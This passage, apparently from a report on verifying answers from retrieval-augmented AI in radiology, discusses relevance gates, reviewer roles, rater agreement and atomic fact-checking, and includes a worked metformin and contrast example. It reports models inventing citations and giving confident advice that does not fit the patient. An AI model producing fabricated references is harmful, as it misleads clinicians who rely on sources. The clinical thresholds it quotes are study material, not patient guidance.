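The word "transplant" does not appear in the question, the passage or the answer, so no check limited to those texts can find the error. If the doctor had mentioned the transplant and the search had returned the list of exclusions, a check could in principle have found the conflict.

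Some exclusions are easy to overlook even with the patient's details at hand. A healthy 33-year-old who has never smoked sounds like a low-risk adult but is too young for the guideline. The right rule also depends on why the patient had the scan, because radiologists use a separate system, Lung-RADS, for people in a screening programme. Classing a patient as "low-risk" also takes judgement. According to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Fleischner Society Recommendations for Follow-Up of Lung Nodules*, the clinician has to weigh characteristics such as age, heavy smoking, the nodule's margins and whether it lies in an upper lobe. When a doctor types "low-risk", the system has no way to check that judgement.

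### What a relevance gate would release and block

Wind and colleagues' data can be used to estimate how a relevance check would have performed on radiology questions. A radiologist with seven years' experience assessed the evidence report that RaR had compiled for each of the 104 main questions. To count as relevant, a report had to contain findings, clues or possible diagnoses that applied to the question, and nothing incorrect or off-topic. Only 48 reports met this definition. All 25 models used the same reports, so the radiologist's labels apply to every model.

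The published counts give the following table for GPT-5 and for Llama3.3-8B, a much smaller model.

| Model and answer | Relevant report (48 questions) | Report not relevant (56 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, right | 45 | 47 |
| GPT-5, wrong | 3 | 9 |
| Llama3.3-8B, right | 30 | 38 |
| Llama3.3-8B, wrong | 18 | 18 |

Suppose a relevance check had released only the answers based on relevant reports. For GPT-5, it would have released three wrong answers and blocked 47 correct ones, more than half of the correct answers the model gave. The error rate would have been 6% among the released answers, compared with 12% among all of GPT-5's answers, but with so few errors, the improvement could be due to chance.

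The gate would not have helped Llama3.3-8B. It would have released 48 answers, of which 18 (38%) were wrong, while 32% of the answers it blocked were wrong. Across all 25 models, it would have let through just over a third of the wrong answers and blocked half of the right ones.

Wind and colleagues call a wrong answer based on a relevant report a hallucination. This is an unusual definition, because a model can pick the wrong option without inventing anything. They give an average hallucination rate of 9.2%, but this is a share of all 104 questions, including the 56 on which a hallucination was impossible by definition. Among the 48 questions with a relevant report, the rate is about 20%:

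0.092 × 104 / 48 ≈ 0.20.

The choice of denominator also affects the comparison with the 65 board-style questions from Munich. The average hallucination rate was again 9.2%, which Wind and colleagues interpret as a sign that hallucination behaviour is stable. But the radiologist judged the report relevant for 48 of the 65 questions, a much larger share than in the main set. The models were wrong about 12.5% of the time on those 48, clearly less often than on the main questions.

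A relevance gate would have done even worse on the Munich questions. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered all 17 questions that lacked a relevant report, and all six of its errors were on questions that had one. The gate would therefore have released all of o3's errors and blocked only correct answers. On average across the 25 models, 89% of the answers the gate would have blocked were correct, compared with 87.5% of those it would have released. Seventeen questions are too few to show that irrelevant reports do no harm, but the result does not support using relevance as a stand-in for correctness.

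The models did not need the report to answer some questions. One question describes very dense material in the lung arteries of a patient who has had vertebroplasty, a procedure in which doctors inject cement into a damaged vertebra. The report was irrelevant, but every model correctly answered that cement had travelled to the lungs.

The definition of relevance was also so strict that a single off-topic statement could disqualify an otherwise useful report. On the 56 questions without a relevant report, the models' average accuracy still rose from 66% without retrieval to 70% with RaR, which suggests that some of these reports helped. On the 48 questions with a relevant report, it rose from about 68% to 81%. Under a looser definition, more right answers would have passed the relevance check, but so would more wrong ones.

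A doctor may reasonably prefer not to see an answer that the retrieved text doesn't support, even if it is correct, because there is nothing to check it against. But a hospital that blocks such answers also blocks many correct ones.

These figures show what a gate would do if it agreed perfectly with one radiologist on multiple-choice questions. Real software would add its own mistakes. The questions also came without full patient records, so cases like the transplant patient's could not occur.

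### Where errors arose in a larger study

Kim and colleagues' study followed the errors through each step in more detail, though it was not about radiology. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about answers to 200 questions. Patients had sent half of the questions to an online medical service, and the other half were modelled on the United States medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The retrieval corpus included PubMed abstracts and articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia.

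The search was the first weak point, as only 22% of the 16 top-ranked passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. It did worse on examination questions (15% of passages relevant) than on patients' questions (28%). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the dense medical histories in examination questions, which make it harder to search for the point that matters. Radiology questions often include such histories too.

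These percentages are not directly comparable with RaR's 46%. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study judged single passages and accepted partial support, while the radiologist in Wind and colleagues' study judged a whole report and rejected it if any of the content was off-topic.

Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse on every measure. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
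|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The largest drop is in the share of GPT-4o's answers without a false statement, which fell from 68% to 62%, or by 12 answers out of 200. Two experts who rated the same statements agreed only moderately on which were true, so small differences should be read with caution. Still, nothing in the table suggests that retrieval made the answers more accurate or complete.

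The experts also traced statements to the passages the models cited. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Relevance therefore made more difference for Llama, the weaker model, than for GPT-4o. But even with a relevant citation, about 3% of GPT-4o's statements were false. The models' answers contained about 20 checkable statements on average. If errors were independent, a 3% error rate would leave at least one false statement in nearly half of answers that long.

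A citation did not guarantee that a source existed, either. Llama produced 38% of its references itself instead of taking them from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77% of those. Many had invented titles, authors or publications. About 10% of GPT-4o's references came from outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 13% of those.

Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to contradict the gains from retrieval in radiology. RaR searched one radiology reference and used the answer options to guide its search. Kim and colleagues searched a huge general corpus, where a question about a rash can return a passage about a film. They also checked every statement in a long answer, while Wind and colleagues only checked whether the model picked the right option. Both models that Kim and colleagues tested are now old, and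 newer ones may use the passages better.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the search

One of the two remedies Kim and colleagues tested was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this using their experts' relevance labels. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, but 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant. GPT-4o, without special training, was more selective but kept only 32% of the relevant passages. A filter that discards this many relevant passages can easily remove the only one that contains a warning.

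The other remedy was to have the model answer the question first, then use that answer as the search query. This raised the share of passages that the trained filter labelled relevant from 13% to 32%, but the filter makes many mistakes, so the true improvement is uncertain. A wrong first answer could also lead the search to passages that seem to confirm it.

Neither remedy worked consistently alone. Together, they raised Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions by 1 to 12 percentage points over the model without retrieval, and four of the gains were statistically significant. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets but did not improve on the other three. These are the best results from tests with different numbers of passages, so a hospital that had to choose the number in advance might see smaller gains. Kim and colleagues measured the improvement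 by exam accuracy, which does not show whether the remedies reduced false statements or restored missing cautions in longer answers.

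## Who is qualified to check the answers

None of the checks and filters described so far would have caught the wrong answer about the transplant patient's lung nodule. A person could have caught it, but only by knowing both that the Fleischner rule excludes people with suppressed immune systems and that this woman takes immunosuppressants. The patient knows she takes them. Her doctor should know too, but may never have read the rule's exclusions. A chest radiologist probably knows the exclusions, but may have received only a request form that mentions a car accident. The right person to check an answer therefore depends on which facts could make it wrong and who knows them.

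### What each reviewer can verify

The table compares eight possible reviewers by their training and what they can look up, so a hospital would still have to test how many errors its own reviewers notice.

| Reviewer | Can verify | May miss | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General radiologist | Fit with the scan and with ordinary practice | Rare diseases, recent changes in a subspecialty | Common findings, routine follow-up |
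| Subspecialist | Correctness within the field, including what colleagues actually do | Problems outside the field | Rare diagnoses, cancer staging, complex MRI protocols |
| Trainee | Whether the cited passage supports the answer | Errors in the passage itself | First check of citations, with a senior colleague available |
| Pharmacist | Contrast dose, drug interactions, allergy precautions | Whether the patient needs the scan | Contrast media |
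| Medical physicist | Radiation dose, scanner settings | Diagnosis and treatment | Dose in pregnancy, scan technique |
| Referring doctor | Whether the answer fits the patient | Errors in the imaging advice | Any answer that depends on the patient's history |
| Guideline librarian | Edition, full wording, exclusions | Anything about the patient | Choice of corpus, disputed citations |
| Patient | Allergies, medicines, pregnancy, earlier reactions | Medical errors | Facts missing from the record |

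A subspecialist is more likely than a general radiologist to notice when a claim supported by its cited paper is overstated for clinical practice. *Custom-Tailored Radiology Research via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that answers research questions from 167,028 abstracts. A board-certified radiologist, meaning one who has passed the specialist examinations, checked 20 of its answers and 20 from a commercial system for hallucinations and found none. However, one response presented a spin-labelling MRI technique as a key way to image the lymphatic system. The cited paper supported this, but the developers considered it overstated for clinical practice. A reviewer looking only for invented claims would not flag it, but someone who images lymphatic vessels every week probably would.

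Checking a dose takes more arithmetic and less judgement than checking other answers. In the contrast-media study by Wada and colleagues, the retrieval system gave a dose of 22.5 to 30 mL for a 15 kg child, which is 1.5 to 2 mL per kilogram. A pharmacist can compare that with the hospital's protocol in seconds, without needing an opinion on the scan. A radiologist would need to judge whether an ultrasound would have spared the child the contrast medium.

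Trainees can do much of the routine work if somebody senior settles the doubtful cases. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, two fourth-year medical students matched patient cases to topics in the Appropriateness Criteria, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) guidance on which examination suits which clinical problem. They discussed disagreements with two attending (fully qualified) radiologists, who had the final say. When a case fitted several topics, the team chose the most acute and life-threatening one. A hospital could organise the checking of citations in the same way, but it would miss mistakes that both trainees make, because only disagreements go to the senior radiologists.

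Referring doctors know their patients and are often the best people to ask whether a patient has had a transplant, but they are less reliable judges of imaging advice. According to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, a primary care doctor whose patient has breast pain may not know which imaging test is best. In *Can ChatGPT and Gemini justify brain CT referrals?*, Potočnik, Thomas and colleagues (2025) blame the poor uptake of referral guidelines in Europe for a substantial number of inappropriate CT scans. A referring doctor who approves the system's choice of scan may be making the same mistake as the system.

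### When the system scores higher than the reviewer

For diagnostic questions, the obvious reviewer is a radiologist. But there is an argument that a radiologist's approval may be worth little:

1. A review makes an answer safer only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong one.
2. Someone who would have got the question wrong is unlikely to recognise a wrong answer to it.
3. On some tests, radiologists get fewer questions right than the system does.
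4. On questions like those, a radiologist's approval therefore adds little.

The first premise is hard to deny. The RaR experiments support the third. In these experiments, Wind and colleagues gave the test to the same board-certified radiologist who judged the relevance of the evidence reports. The radiologist answered every question without looking anything up, and later answered them all again with the reports.

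| Question set | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with reports | Models alone (mean) | Models with reports (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 main questions | 51% | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| 65 board-style questions | 74% | 85% | 81% | 88% |

On the main questions, 17 of the 25 unaided models scored significantly higher than the unaided radiologist. Only Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, scored significantly lower. The reports significantly raised the radiologist's score by 17 points, from 53 right answers to 71 (*P* = 0.010). The 11-point gain on the board-style questions was not significant (*P* = 0.065).

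By a rough calculation, a radiologist with such scores could make more mistaken objections than justified ones when checking GPT-5's answers. Suppose the radiologist answered each question unaided and objected whenever GPT-5's answer differed. GPT-5 got 92 of the 104 main questions right with RaR. If the radiologist and the model made mistakes independently, and the radiologist's wrong choices were spread evenly over the wrong options, the radiologist would object to about 10 of the 12 wrong answers and about 45 of the 92 right ones, so about four out of five objections would be mistaken. With the evidence reports, about 11 objections would be justified and 29 mistaken.

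In practice, mistakes are correlated because some questions are hard for everyone. The radiologist first made the same wrong diagnosis as all 25 models for the boy with nosebleeds, so this method would have missed the error.

The second piece of evidence, *A context-based chatbot surpasses trained radiologists and generic ChatGPT* (Rau, Rau and colleagues, 2023), concerns the choice of examination. It describes accGPT, a chatbot built by giving GPT-3.5-turbo access to 209 ACR criteria documents. On 50 case files, a median of 83% of accGPT's recommendations were "usually appropriate", the highest rating in the criteria. The median was 79% for GPT-4, 70% for GPT-3.5-turbo without the documents, and 66% for the radiologists. The radiologists' experience varied, but Allegretto's *Chatbot performs well in making decisions based on ACR criteria* reports that this made no robust difference to their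 results.

In *Enhancing chatbot performance for imaging recommendations*, Rau, Bamberg and colleagues (2024) switched to GPT-4 and improved the prompts. This later version also outperformed general radiologists. According to Health Imaging's *Providing chatbots with guideline context significantly improves their imaging recs*, it could identify patients who needed no imaging, which was difficult for the other chatbots.

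These comparisons are limited evidence about whether radiologists can check the answers. The score measured agreement with the ACR criteria, which accGPT had in its corpus. The radiologists averaged a minute per case over 50 cases, which left little time to look up a guideline. The result shows that a program with the right document applies it more consistently than radiologists working at that speed. It doesn't show that the radiologists' departures from the criteria would have harmed anyone, or that they would have missed a wrong recommendation with the document in front of them.

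### Checking an answer against its source

The second premise is the weakest, because checking an answer is a different task from producing one. A doctor who can't remember which MRI contrast agent passes into the bile can quickly confirm the answer "gadoxetic acid" when shown a passage on how the liver excretes it. A radiologist who has forgotten an ACR recommendation can also check it if the system names its source. The newer accGPT names its sources, and it chose the same source documents every time it received the same case.

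The radiologist's improvement in the RaR study partly supports this reply. With the reports, only three of the 25 models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3) did significantly better than the radiologist on the main questions, and none did on the board-style ones. But the radiologist still got 33 of the 104 main questions wrong. Some of the improvement could also have come from attempting the questions twice, since nobody repeated the test without the reports. The experiment also never asked the radiologist to accept or reject a model's answer, so the task only resembled checking, which studies that plant errors for reviewers to find test directly.

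Experts in general medicine also agree more on whether a text supports a claim than on whether the claim is true. Kim and colleagues had two annotators label the same items independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.76 for whether a passage supported a statement and 0.51 for whether a statement in a model's answer was factually correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that judgements of fact vary with each clinician's background knowledge. A reviewer who can compare the statement with a passage needs that knowledge less.

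This reply addresses only part of the reviewer's job, because an outdated guideline supports an outdated answer. For the 56 main questions without a relevant report, the reviewer would have to find another source or rely on memory, where the argument fully applies.

### Images, single readers and patients

Another reply is that written questions leave out the skill radiologists train for longest, which is reading scans. *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information* reports results on 106 musculoskeletal cases. GPT-4 diagnosed 43% correctly from written descriptions, while GPT-4V, which could process images, diagnosed 8% correctly from the images. A radiology resident got 41% right and a board-certified radiologist 53%. Both models are old, so the 8% doesn't show how well current systems read images. But the gap suggests that whoever writes the description does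 a large part of the diagnostic work before a text-only system starts.

In a hospital, the radiologist can usually open the scan and check whether the question describes it correctly. If the question mentions a solid nodule but the scan shows a partly hazy one, the answer may follow the wrong guideline even if the system handled the text well. The radiologist is more likely to notice this than any other reviewer in the table. This advantage does not apply to questions about contrast dose or fasting, because the scan does not help check those answers.

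Judging a profession by one person is also risky. The 95% confidence interval around the RaR radiologist's 51% runs from 41% to 62%, and it reflects only the limited number of questions, not the differences between radiologists. In the earlier RadioRAG study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that a radiologist got 65 of the same 104 questions right (63%), when the questions did not yet have answer options. Either two radiologists differed by 12 questions, or one radiologist's score changed by that much between sittings. The 80 questions from RSNA cases also cover 18 subspecialties, from breast imaging to paediatrics. A radiologist can pass a question far outside their own field to a colleague, but the test did not allow this. The accGPT comparison does not rely on one person, since it included several radiologists.

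The estimates of what a relevance gate would release also depend on this one radiologist's judgements of relevance. Wind and colleagues write that the radiologist also assessed whether the models' answers were correct, but had no access to the reference answers before the paper was submitted. For all 25 models, the published counts of correct answers exactly match the scores from the answer key. The answers were therefore probably marked using the key, which a reviewer in a hospital does not have.

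The last reply is that clinicians know things about the patient that nobody typed into the system. None of these tests measures this advantage, which could be large, but radiologists don't automatically have it. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* reports that referring doctors still write inadequate reasons for examinations despite efforts to educate them. The research it describes used records from the University of California, San Francisco, with 740,867 notes for 77,626 examinations, or nearly ten per examination. Under time pressure, radiologists may read just a few notes or rely on the request alone, in which case they have little more information about the patient than the system does.

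The argument is strongest against a radiologist who approves an answer from memory and much weaker against one who has the source, the scan and the record open.

### How far experts agree on the severity of errors

Reviewers also have to decide how much an error matters, since a hospital may want to treat harmless and dangerous errors differently. Farajiamiri and colleagues tested how well experts agree on this, using the 572 wrong options from the two RaR question sets (three for each of 104 questions and four for each of 65).

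Three raters judged what would probably happen if a clinician accepted each option as the final diagnosis. Two were board-certified radiologists with ten and eight years' experience, one of whom had also taken the RaR test. The third was a final-year resident with five years' experience. They worked independently and did not know which options the models had chosen. "High" severity meant plausible substantial harm, a major diagnostic delay or risky mismanagement. "Moderate" meant a delay or suboptimal care with limited or reversible effects, and "low" meant the error was unlikely to make a meaningful difference.

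The study reports 72% raw agreement, but raw agreement can mislead, because raters who pick labels at random also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

To find *P*, take each wrong option and count how many of the three possible pairs of raters agree. The option scores 1 if all three raters chose the same label, 1/3 if two did, and 0 if all three differed. *P* is the average over all the options. *P*ₑ is the average that chance would produce, given how often the raters used each label. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of low, moderate and high labels, then

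*P*ₑ = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃².

Here *P* was 0.46 and *P*ₑ was 0.34, so

κ = (0.46 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.18.

Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, so the raters got less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Farajiamiri and colleagues do not define the 72%, but it must be a different measure from *P*, since a *P* of 0.72 would give a kappa of 0.58. It may be the average share of raters who chose the most popular label for an option. Three raters choosing at random among three equally common labels would score 63% on that measure.

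Kappa may make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. This version of kappa treats the labels as unrelated categories, so a split between low and moderate counts as much as one between low and high. The raters might also have agreed more about a real patient, because here they had to predict consequences without knowing the clinical setting or whether anyone would catch the mistake in time.

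The combined labels were 25% low, 52% moderate and 23% high. When all three raters chose different labels, the study used the middle one, which is always "moderate". A *P*ₑ of 0.34 means that the raters used the three labels almost equally often, so some of the 52% probably comes from this rule. The percentages also cover all the wrong options on the test, including those that models rarely chose, so they do not mean that 23% of a system's mistakes are dangerous. Farajiamiri and colleagues treat the severity results as exploratory.

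Rau and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for accGPT's consistency, but high agreement doesn't prove good judgement, because a program can consistently make the same mistake.

### When to involve a second reader

With a kappa of 0.18, one person's severity label depends almost as much on the rater as on the error. A hospital that uses such labels, for instance to report how many serious errors its system makes, needs at least two independent raters and a way to resolve their differences. Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest larger panels, structured adjudication (a set procedure for settling disagreements) or severity ratings expressed as probabilities. A simple version of the last idea is to record the split itself, such as "two moderate, one high".

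For a single answer, a second reader is most useful when the first reader wants to reject a claim that the cited source supports. The first reader may have spotted an outdated rule or an exclusion. But in the calculation with GPT-5, most of the radiologist's objections were mistaken, and acting on them would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. A second reader is less necessary for checking only whether a short passage supports a claim, since experts agree fairly well on that.

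The second reader should have information that the first lacks. In the transplant case, another chest radiologist with the same request form would probably miss the same fact, but a call to the woman's doctor could settle the matter. If the dispute is about the wording of a guideline, the librarian is more useful than the radiologist or the doctor.

Another language model is poorly suited to checking the answers, especially if it works from the same retrieved text. Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models the same evidence reports. On three of the 169 questions, at least 80% of the models chose the same answer, but fewer than 40% were right. An earlier version of the study, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), lists a question on which 82% of the models chose option A and none chose the correct option, D.

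If two human readers still disagree, an adjudicator has to decide. The students' supervisors did this in the image-ordering study, but they knew whose opinion they were judging. AuntMinnie's *GPT-4o matches experienced radiologists for follow-up imaging recs* describes a study in which GPT-4o, a resident and a board-certified radiologist each recommended follow-up for 100 cancer-imaging cases, and two senior radiologists rated the recommendations without knowing who had written them. A hospital could do the same with disputed answers by giving the adjudicator both versions, the source and the patient's record, without saying which version came from the system. The adjudicator can still be wrong, so a later audit should include adjudicated answers too.

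## How a radiologist checks one answer

A radiologist with the source, the scan and the patient's record open still needs a method for working through them, because doctors without one improvise. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described rereading the output, asking the model more questions, relying on gut feeling and checking whether the cited sources were reliable. A doctor could do all of this and still approve the answer about the transplant patient.

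In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), three pharmacists followed a stricter routine to check a chatbot's advice about an acne drug. Each pharmacist listed the claims, judged them one at a time, looked for contradictions and risks to the patient, searched for evidence, and asked what the advice had left out. A radiologist can check a retrieval-augmented answer in much the same way, but also has to check which edition of the source it used and whether the advice fits the patient. The table gives a workable order for these checks, though the sequence as a whole still needs testing.

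| Step | Error it can catch | What software can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question and the patient facts | A question that omits or misstates something about the patient | Recent blood results, medicines and allergies from the record |
| Split the answer into single claims | A false claim inside a mostly correct sentence | A draft list of claims |
| Open the cited passage for each claim | Unsupported claims, invented references | The passage beside each claim |
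| Confirm edition and date | Outdated advice | Edition, revision date, any newer version |
| Compare numbers, units, side and negation | Wrong dose, wrong side, a lost "not" | Highlighted differences between claim and passage |
| Test applicability | A correct rule for the wrong patient | The rule's conditions as a checklist |
| Look for omissions and contrary evidence | Missing cautions, conflicts between authorities | A second search and a list of contraindications |
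| Accept, correct or reject, and record why | Mistakes that recur in later answers | A form with the facts, claims and sources filled in |

### A contrast-media question

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman is in hospital with abdominal pain. She takes metformin, a common diabetes drug that the kidneys remove from the body. If her kidneys fail, metformin can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, an excess of lactic acid in the blood. This condition has killed about half of the patients in reported cases. Her doctors want a CT scan with an iodinated contrast medium, which may further damage kidneys that already work badly.

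One of the doctors tells the system that she takes metformin and has an eGFR of 38, and asks whether she has to stop the drug before a CT with intravenous contrast. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in mL/min/1.73 m², and a lower value means worse function. The system answers:

> Metformin can continue before and after intravenous iodinated contrast if the patient has no acute kidney injury and an eGFR of at least 30. This patient's eGFR is 38, so she does not need to stop it. Halve the contrast dose to protect her kidneys.

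For all of this, the answer cites the metformin chapter of the American College of Radiology's *ACR Manual on Contrast Media* (2024).

The radiologist reads the patient's record before the answer. The eGFR of 38 is right, but three days ago it was 62, and the admission note gives a diagnosis of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The doctor's question didn't mention the injury. The injury makes the 38 less reliable, because eGFR is calculated from creatinine, a waste product that can take days to rise in the blood after the kidneys begin to fail. The radiologist could add the diagnosis and ask the system again, but would then have to check the new answer.

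The original answer contains four claims: the general rule about metformin, the patient's eGFR, the conclusion that she need not stop the drug, and the advice to halve the dose. A careless split would shorten the first claim to "metformin can continue if the eGFR is at least 30" and lose the condition about acute kidney injury. Software can make the same mistake. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) guards against it with a prompt, used on retrieved evidence, that instructs the model to extract "if X, then Y" rules as well as plain facts and numbers, and to list contraindications separately.

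Next, the radiologist opens the metformin chapter, which supports the general rule but not the claim about halving the dose. The chapter includes a dose range that could mislead a hurried reader, but it applies to gadolinium-based agents, which radiologists use in MRI. The eGFR isn't in the manual either, but the radiologist has already found it in the record.

The radiologist needs to check the chapter's revision history as well as the edition on the cover. The manual came out in July 2024, and AuntMinnie's *ACR releases contrast media manual update* reports a 2025 edition. The American College of Radiology's web page for the *Contrast Manual* lists only one chapter as updated in 2025, on a rare disease linked to some MRI contrast agents, so the metformin rules should still stand. But those rules are older than the cover suggests, because the chapter's revision history ends in 2014 and the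 manual's general history adds only a changed footnote in 2016. Old advice can still be current, as with the Fleischner guideline, but the radiologist should know which date the system is showing.

In both texts, the threshold is 30, the condition is "at least", and the contrast goes into a vein. Replacing "at least" with "below" would reverse the rule. The radiologist also needs to check the units when a question gives creatinine instead of eGFR, since a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L.

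The metformin rule in the answer is supported and correct, but it doesn't apply to this patient, so the answer's conclusion is wrong. The American College of Radiology divides patients on metformin into two categories, and the answer quotes the rule for Category I, patients with no acute kidney injury and an eGFR of at least 30. This woman has acute kidney injury, so she belongs in Category II whatever her eGFR. She should stop metformin by the time of the scan, stay off it for 48 hours afterwards, and restart only after a new test shows normal kidney function. Category II also includes patients with an eGFR below 30 and those having a catheter examination that could send debris into the kidney arteries.

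To look for omissions and contrary evidence, the radiologist has to read beyond the cited chapter. The manual's chapter on kidney injury advises against reducing the contrast dose in high-risk patients, because the images may be too poor to use. The answer's advice to halve the dose therefore contradicts the system's own source. The answer also omits the chapter's guidance that it is probably prudent to avoid contrast in acute kidney injury when possible, and that a CT without contrast or an ultrasound may be enough. It also doesn't mention that a patient who does need contrast should get intravenous fluid, unless a condition such as heart failure makes that risky.

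A wider search shows that the authorities disagree. The American drug regulator, the FDA, relaxed its advice on metformin in 2016 after a review found the drug safe in mild and some moderate kidney impairment, but its rule on contrast remained stricter than the College's. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World's summary, patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 should stop metformin at or before the scan, as should those with a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure. The Medical Letter also gives 60 as the threshold for a 48-hour break. A patient with a stable eGFR of 38 could therefore continue metformin under the College's rule but not under the FDA's.

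A footnote in the manual acknowledges this conflict and argues that the evidence allows the looser rule. Guidance elsewhere varies too. In a presentation published by the European Medicines Agency, Clement lists European and Australasian guidelines with the same threshold of 30, British guidance that refers patients below 60 to a clinician, and European product information that makes no exception for good kidney function. Comparing claims with passages cannot settle such a conflict, so the hospital has to decide in advance which authority its system and reviewers follow.

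The radiologist rejects the answer and writes a new one that says to stop metformin, reconsider whether the scan needs contrast, and, if it does, use the standard dose and give fluid if it is safe. Refusing contrast automatically would also be a mistake. The American College of Cardiology's *Contrast Media in Advanced Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) warns that fear of kidney injury often leads doctors to choose a less suitable scan, which may delay the diagnosis.

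The record should include the reason for the rejection, because developers could not tell what to fix from "wrong" alone. The fact-checkers in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) had four labels for the evidence on a passage's accuracy: evidence shows an error, missing evidence suggests an error, evidence shows that the passage is correct, or the checker found nothing either way. The first label fits the dose advice, since the manual shows the error. None of the four fits the metformin rule, which is correct in general, so a radiology department would need another label for advice that is correct but does not apply to the case. The department could then see whether the main problem was the system's sources or the questions that doctors type.

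### Atomic fact-checking

Software can now attempt several of these steps on its own. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a system that checks and corrects its own answers against cancer guidelines. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that makes sense and can be verified by itself, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". The main version used GPT-4o throughout and worked as follows:

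1. The software retrieves the seven guideline passages most similar to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.
2. The model splits the answer into atomic facts.
3. For each fact, the software retrieves the seven passages most similar to that fact, and the model marks it TRUE or FALSE.
4. The model rewrites every FALSE fact and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

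Vladika and colleagues found that a new search, as in the third step, worked better than checking facts against the passages used for the original answer. In the contrast case, a search for the dose claim could find the chapter on kidney injury, which the original answer did not cite.

The software also accepts the question as a source, so that it doesn't reject a patient's age or test result just because it isn't in a guideline. But this means it cannot detect a mistyped eGFR. It would probably also approve the advice to continue metformin, since the question doesn't mention kidney injury and the manual supports the rule.

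The study covered radiation oncology, neurology and real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment). It did not test radiology questions. Human raters checked the software's verdicts and compared the answers before and after correction.

| Question set | Questions | Atomic facts | False facts flagged | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
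|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 50 | 428 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, test set | 60 | 404 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour board | 40 | 519 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 474 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On the three sets not used for tuning, the software flagged only about half of the false facts, so a radiologist still needs to check the claims it doesn't flag. A flag is a good reason to look closely at a claim. A high share of the flags on the test set were correct, so a radiologist would waste little time on false alarms there.

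The abstract's hallucination detection rate of up to 80% comes from a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. The study defined hallucinations as factually incorrect statements that contradict established knowledge and counted them separately from other inaccuracies. The GPT-4o version detected 50% of them on the tuning set, 38% on the test set and 25% on the tumour-board cases. These percentages are based on very few hallucinations. Judging by the published rates, the GPT-4o version probably detected two out of four, three out of eight and one out of four.

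Other inaccuracies were more common in the tumour-board answers, affecting about 5% of the facts, and the software caught roughly a quarter of them. About 20 inaccuracies remained uncorrected across 40 cases, even though half of the answers had improved.

The answers behind the 50% improvement were also rated the least rigorously. One medically trained scientist rated these tumour-board answers, supervised by the physician who had written the software's prompts. On the test set, where the improvement was 10%, or six answers, four physicians rated independently and blind, and a fifth settled ties. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference in improvement to the questions, since the test questions came from guideline passages and left little to correct, while real cases had no ready-made answer. The rating method and the questions could both have contributed, and a blinded rating of the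 tumour-board answers would help to separate their effects.

Even the blinded raters rarely agreed on errors. All four gave the same rating in 85% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact of having so few errors, because raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. This does lower kappa, but the figures also imply that when one physician called a verdict wrong, another did so only about a fifth of the time. The study's error-detection rates depend on those judgements.

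Correction can introduce errors too. In the tumour-board set, 17% of the correct facts that the software had wrongly flagged became false after rewriting. A hospital could avoid this by showing the flags to a radiologist and leaving the answer unchanged. The full process also uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, which adds cost and delay.

Checking an answer against sources does not always improve it more than self-refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. On a benchmark of guideline questions that GPT-4o scored automatically, GPT-4o's own answers gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-refine. Recent Gemini models gained about equally from both, while two smaller open models gained more from fact-checking. But self-refine does not make the radiologist's check any easier, because it provides no source passage to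 compare with each claim.

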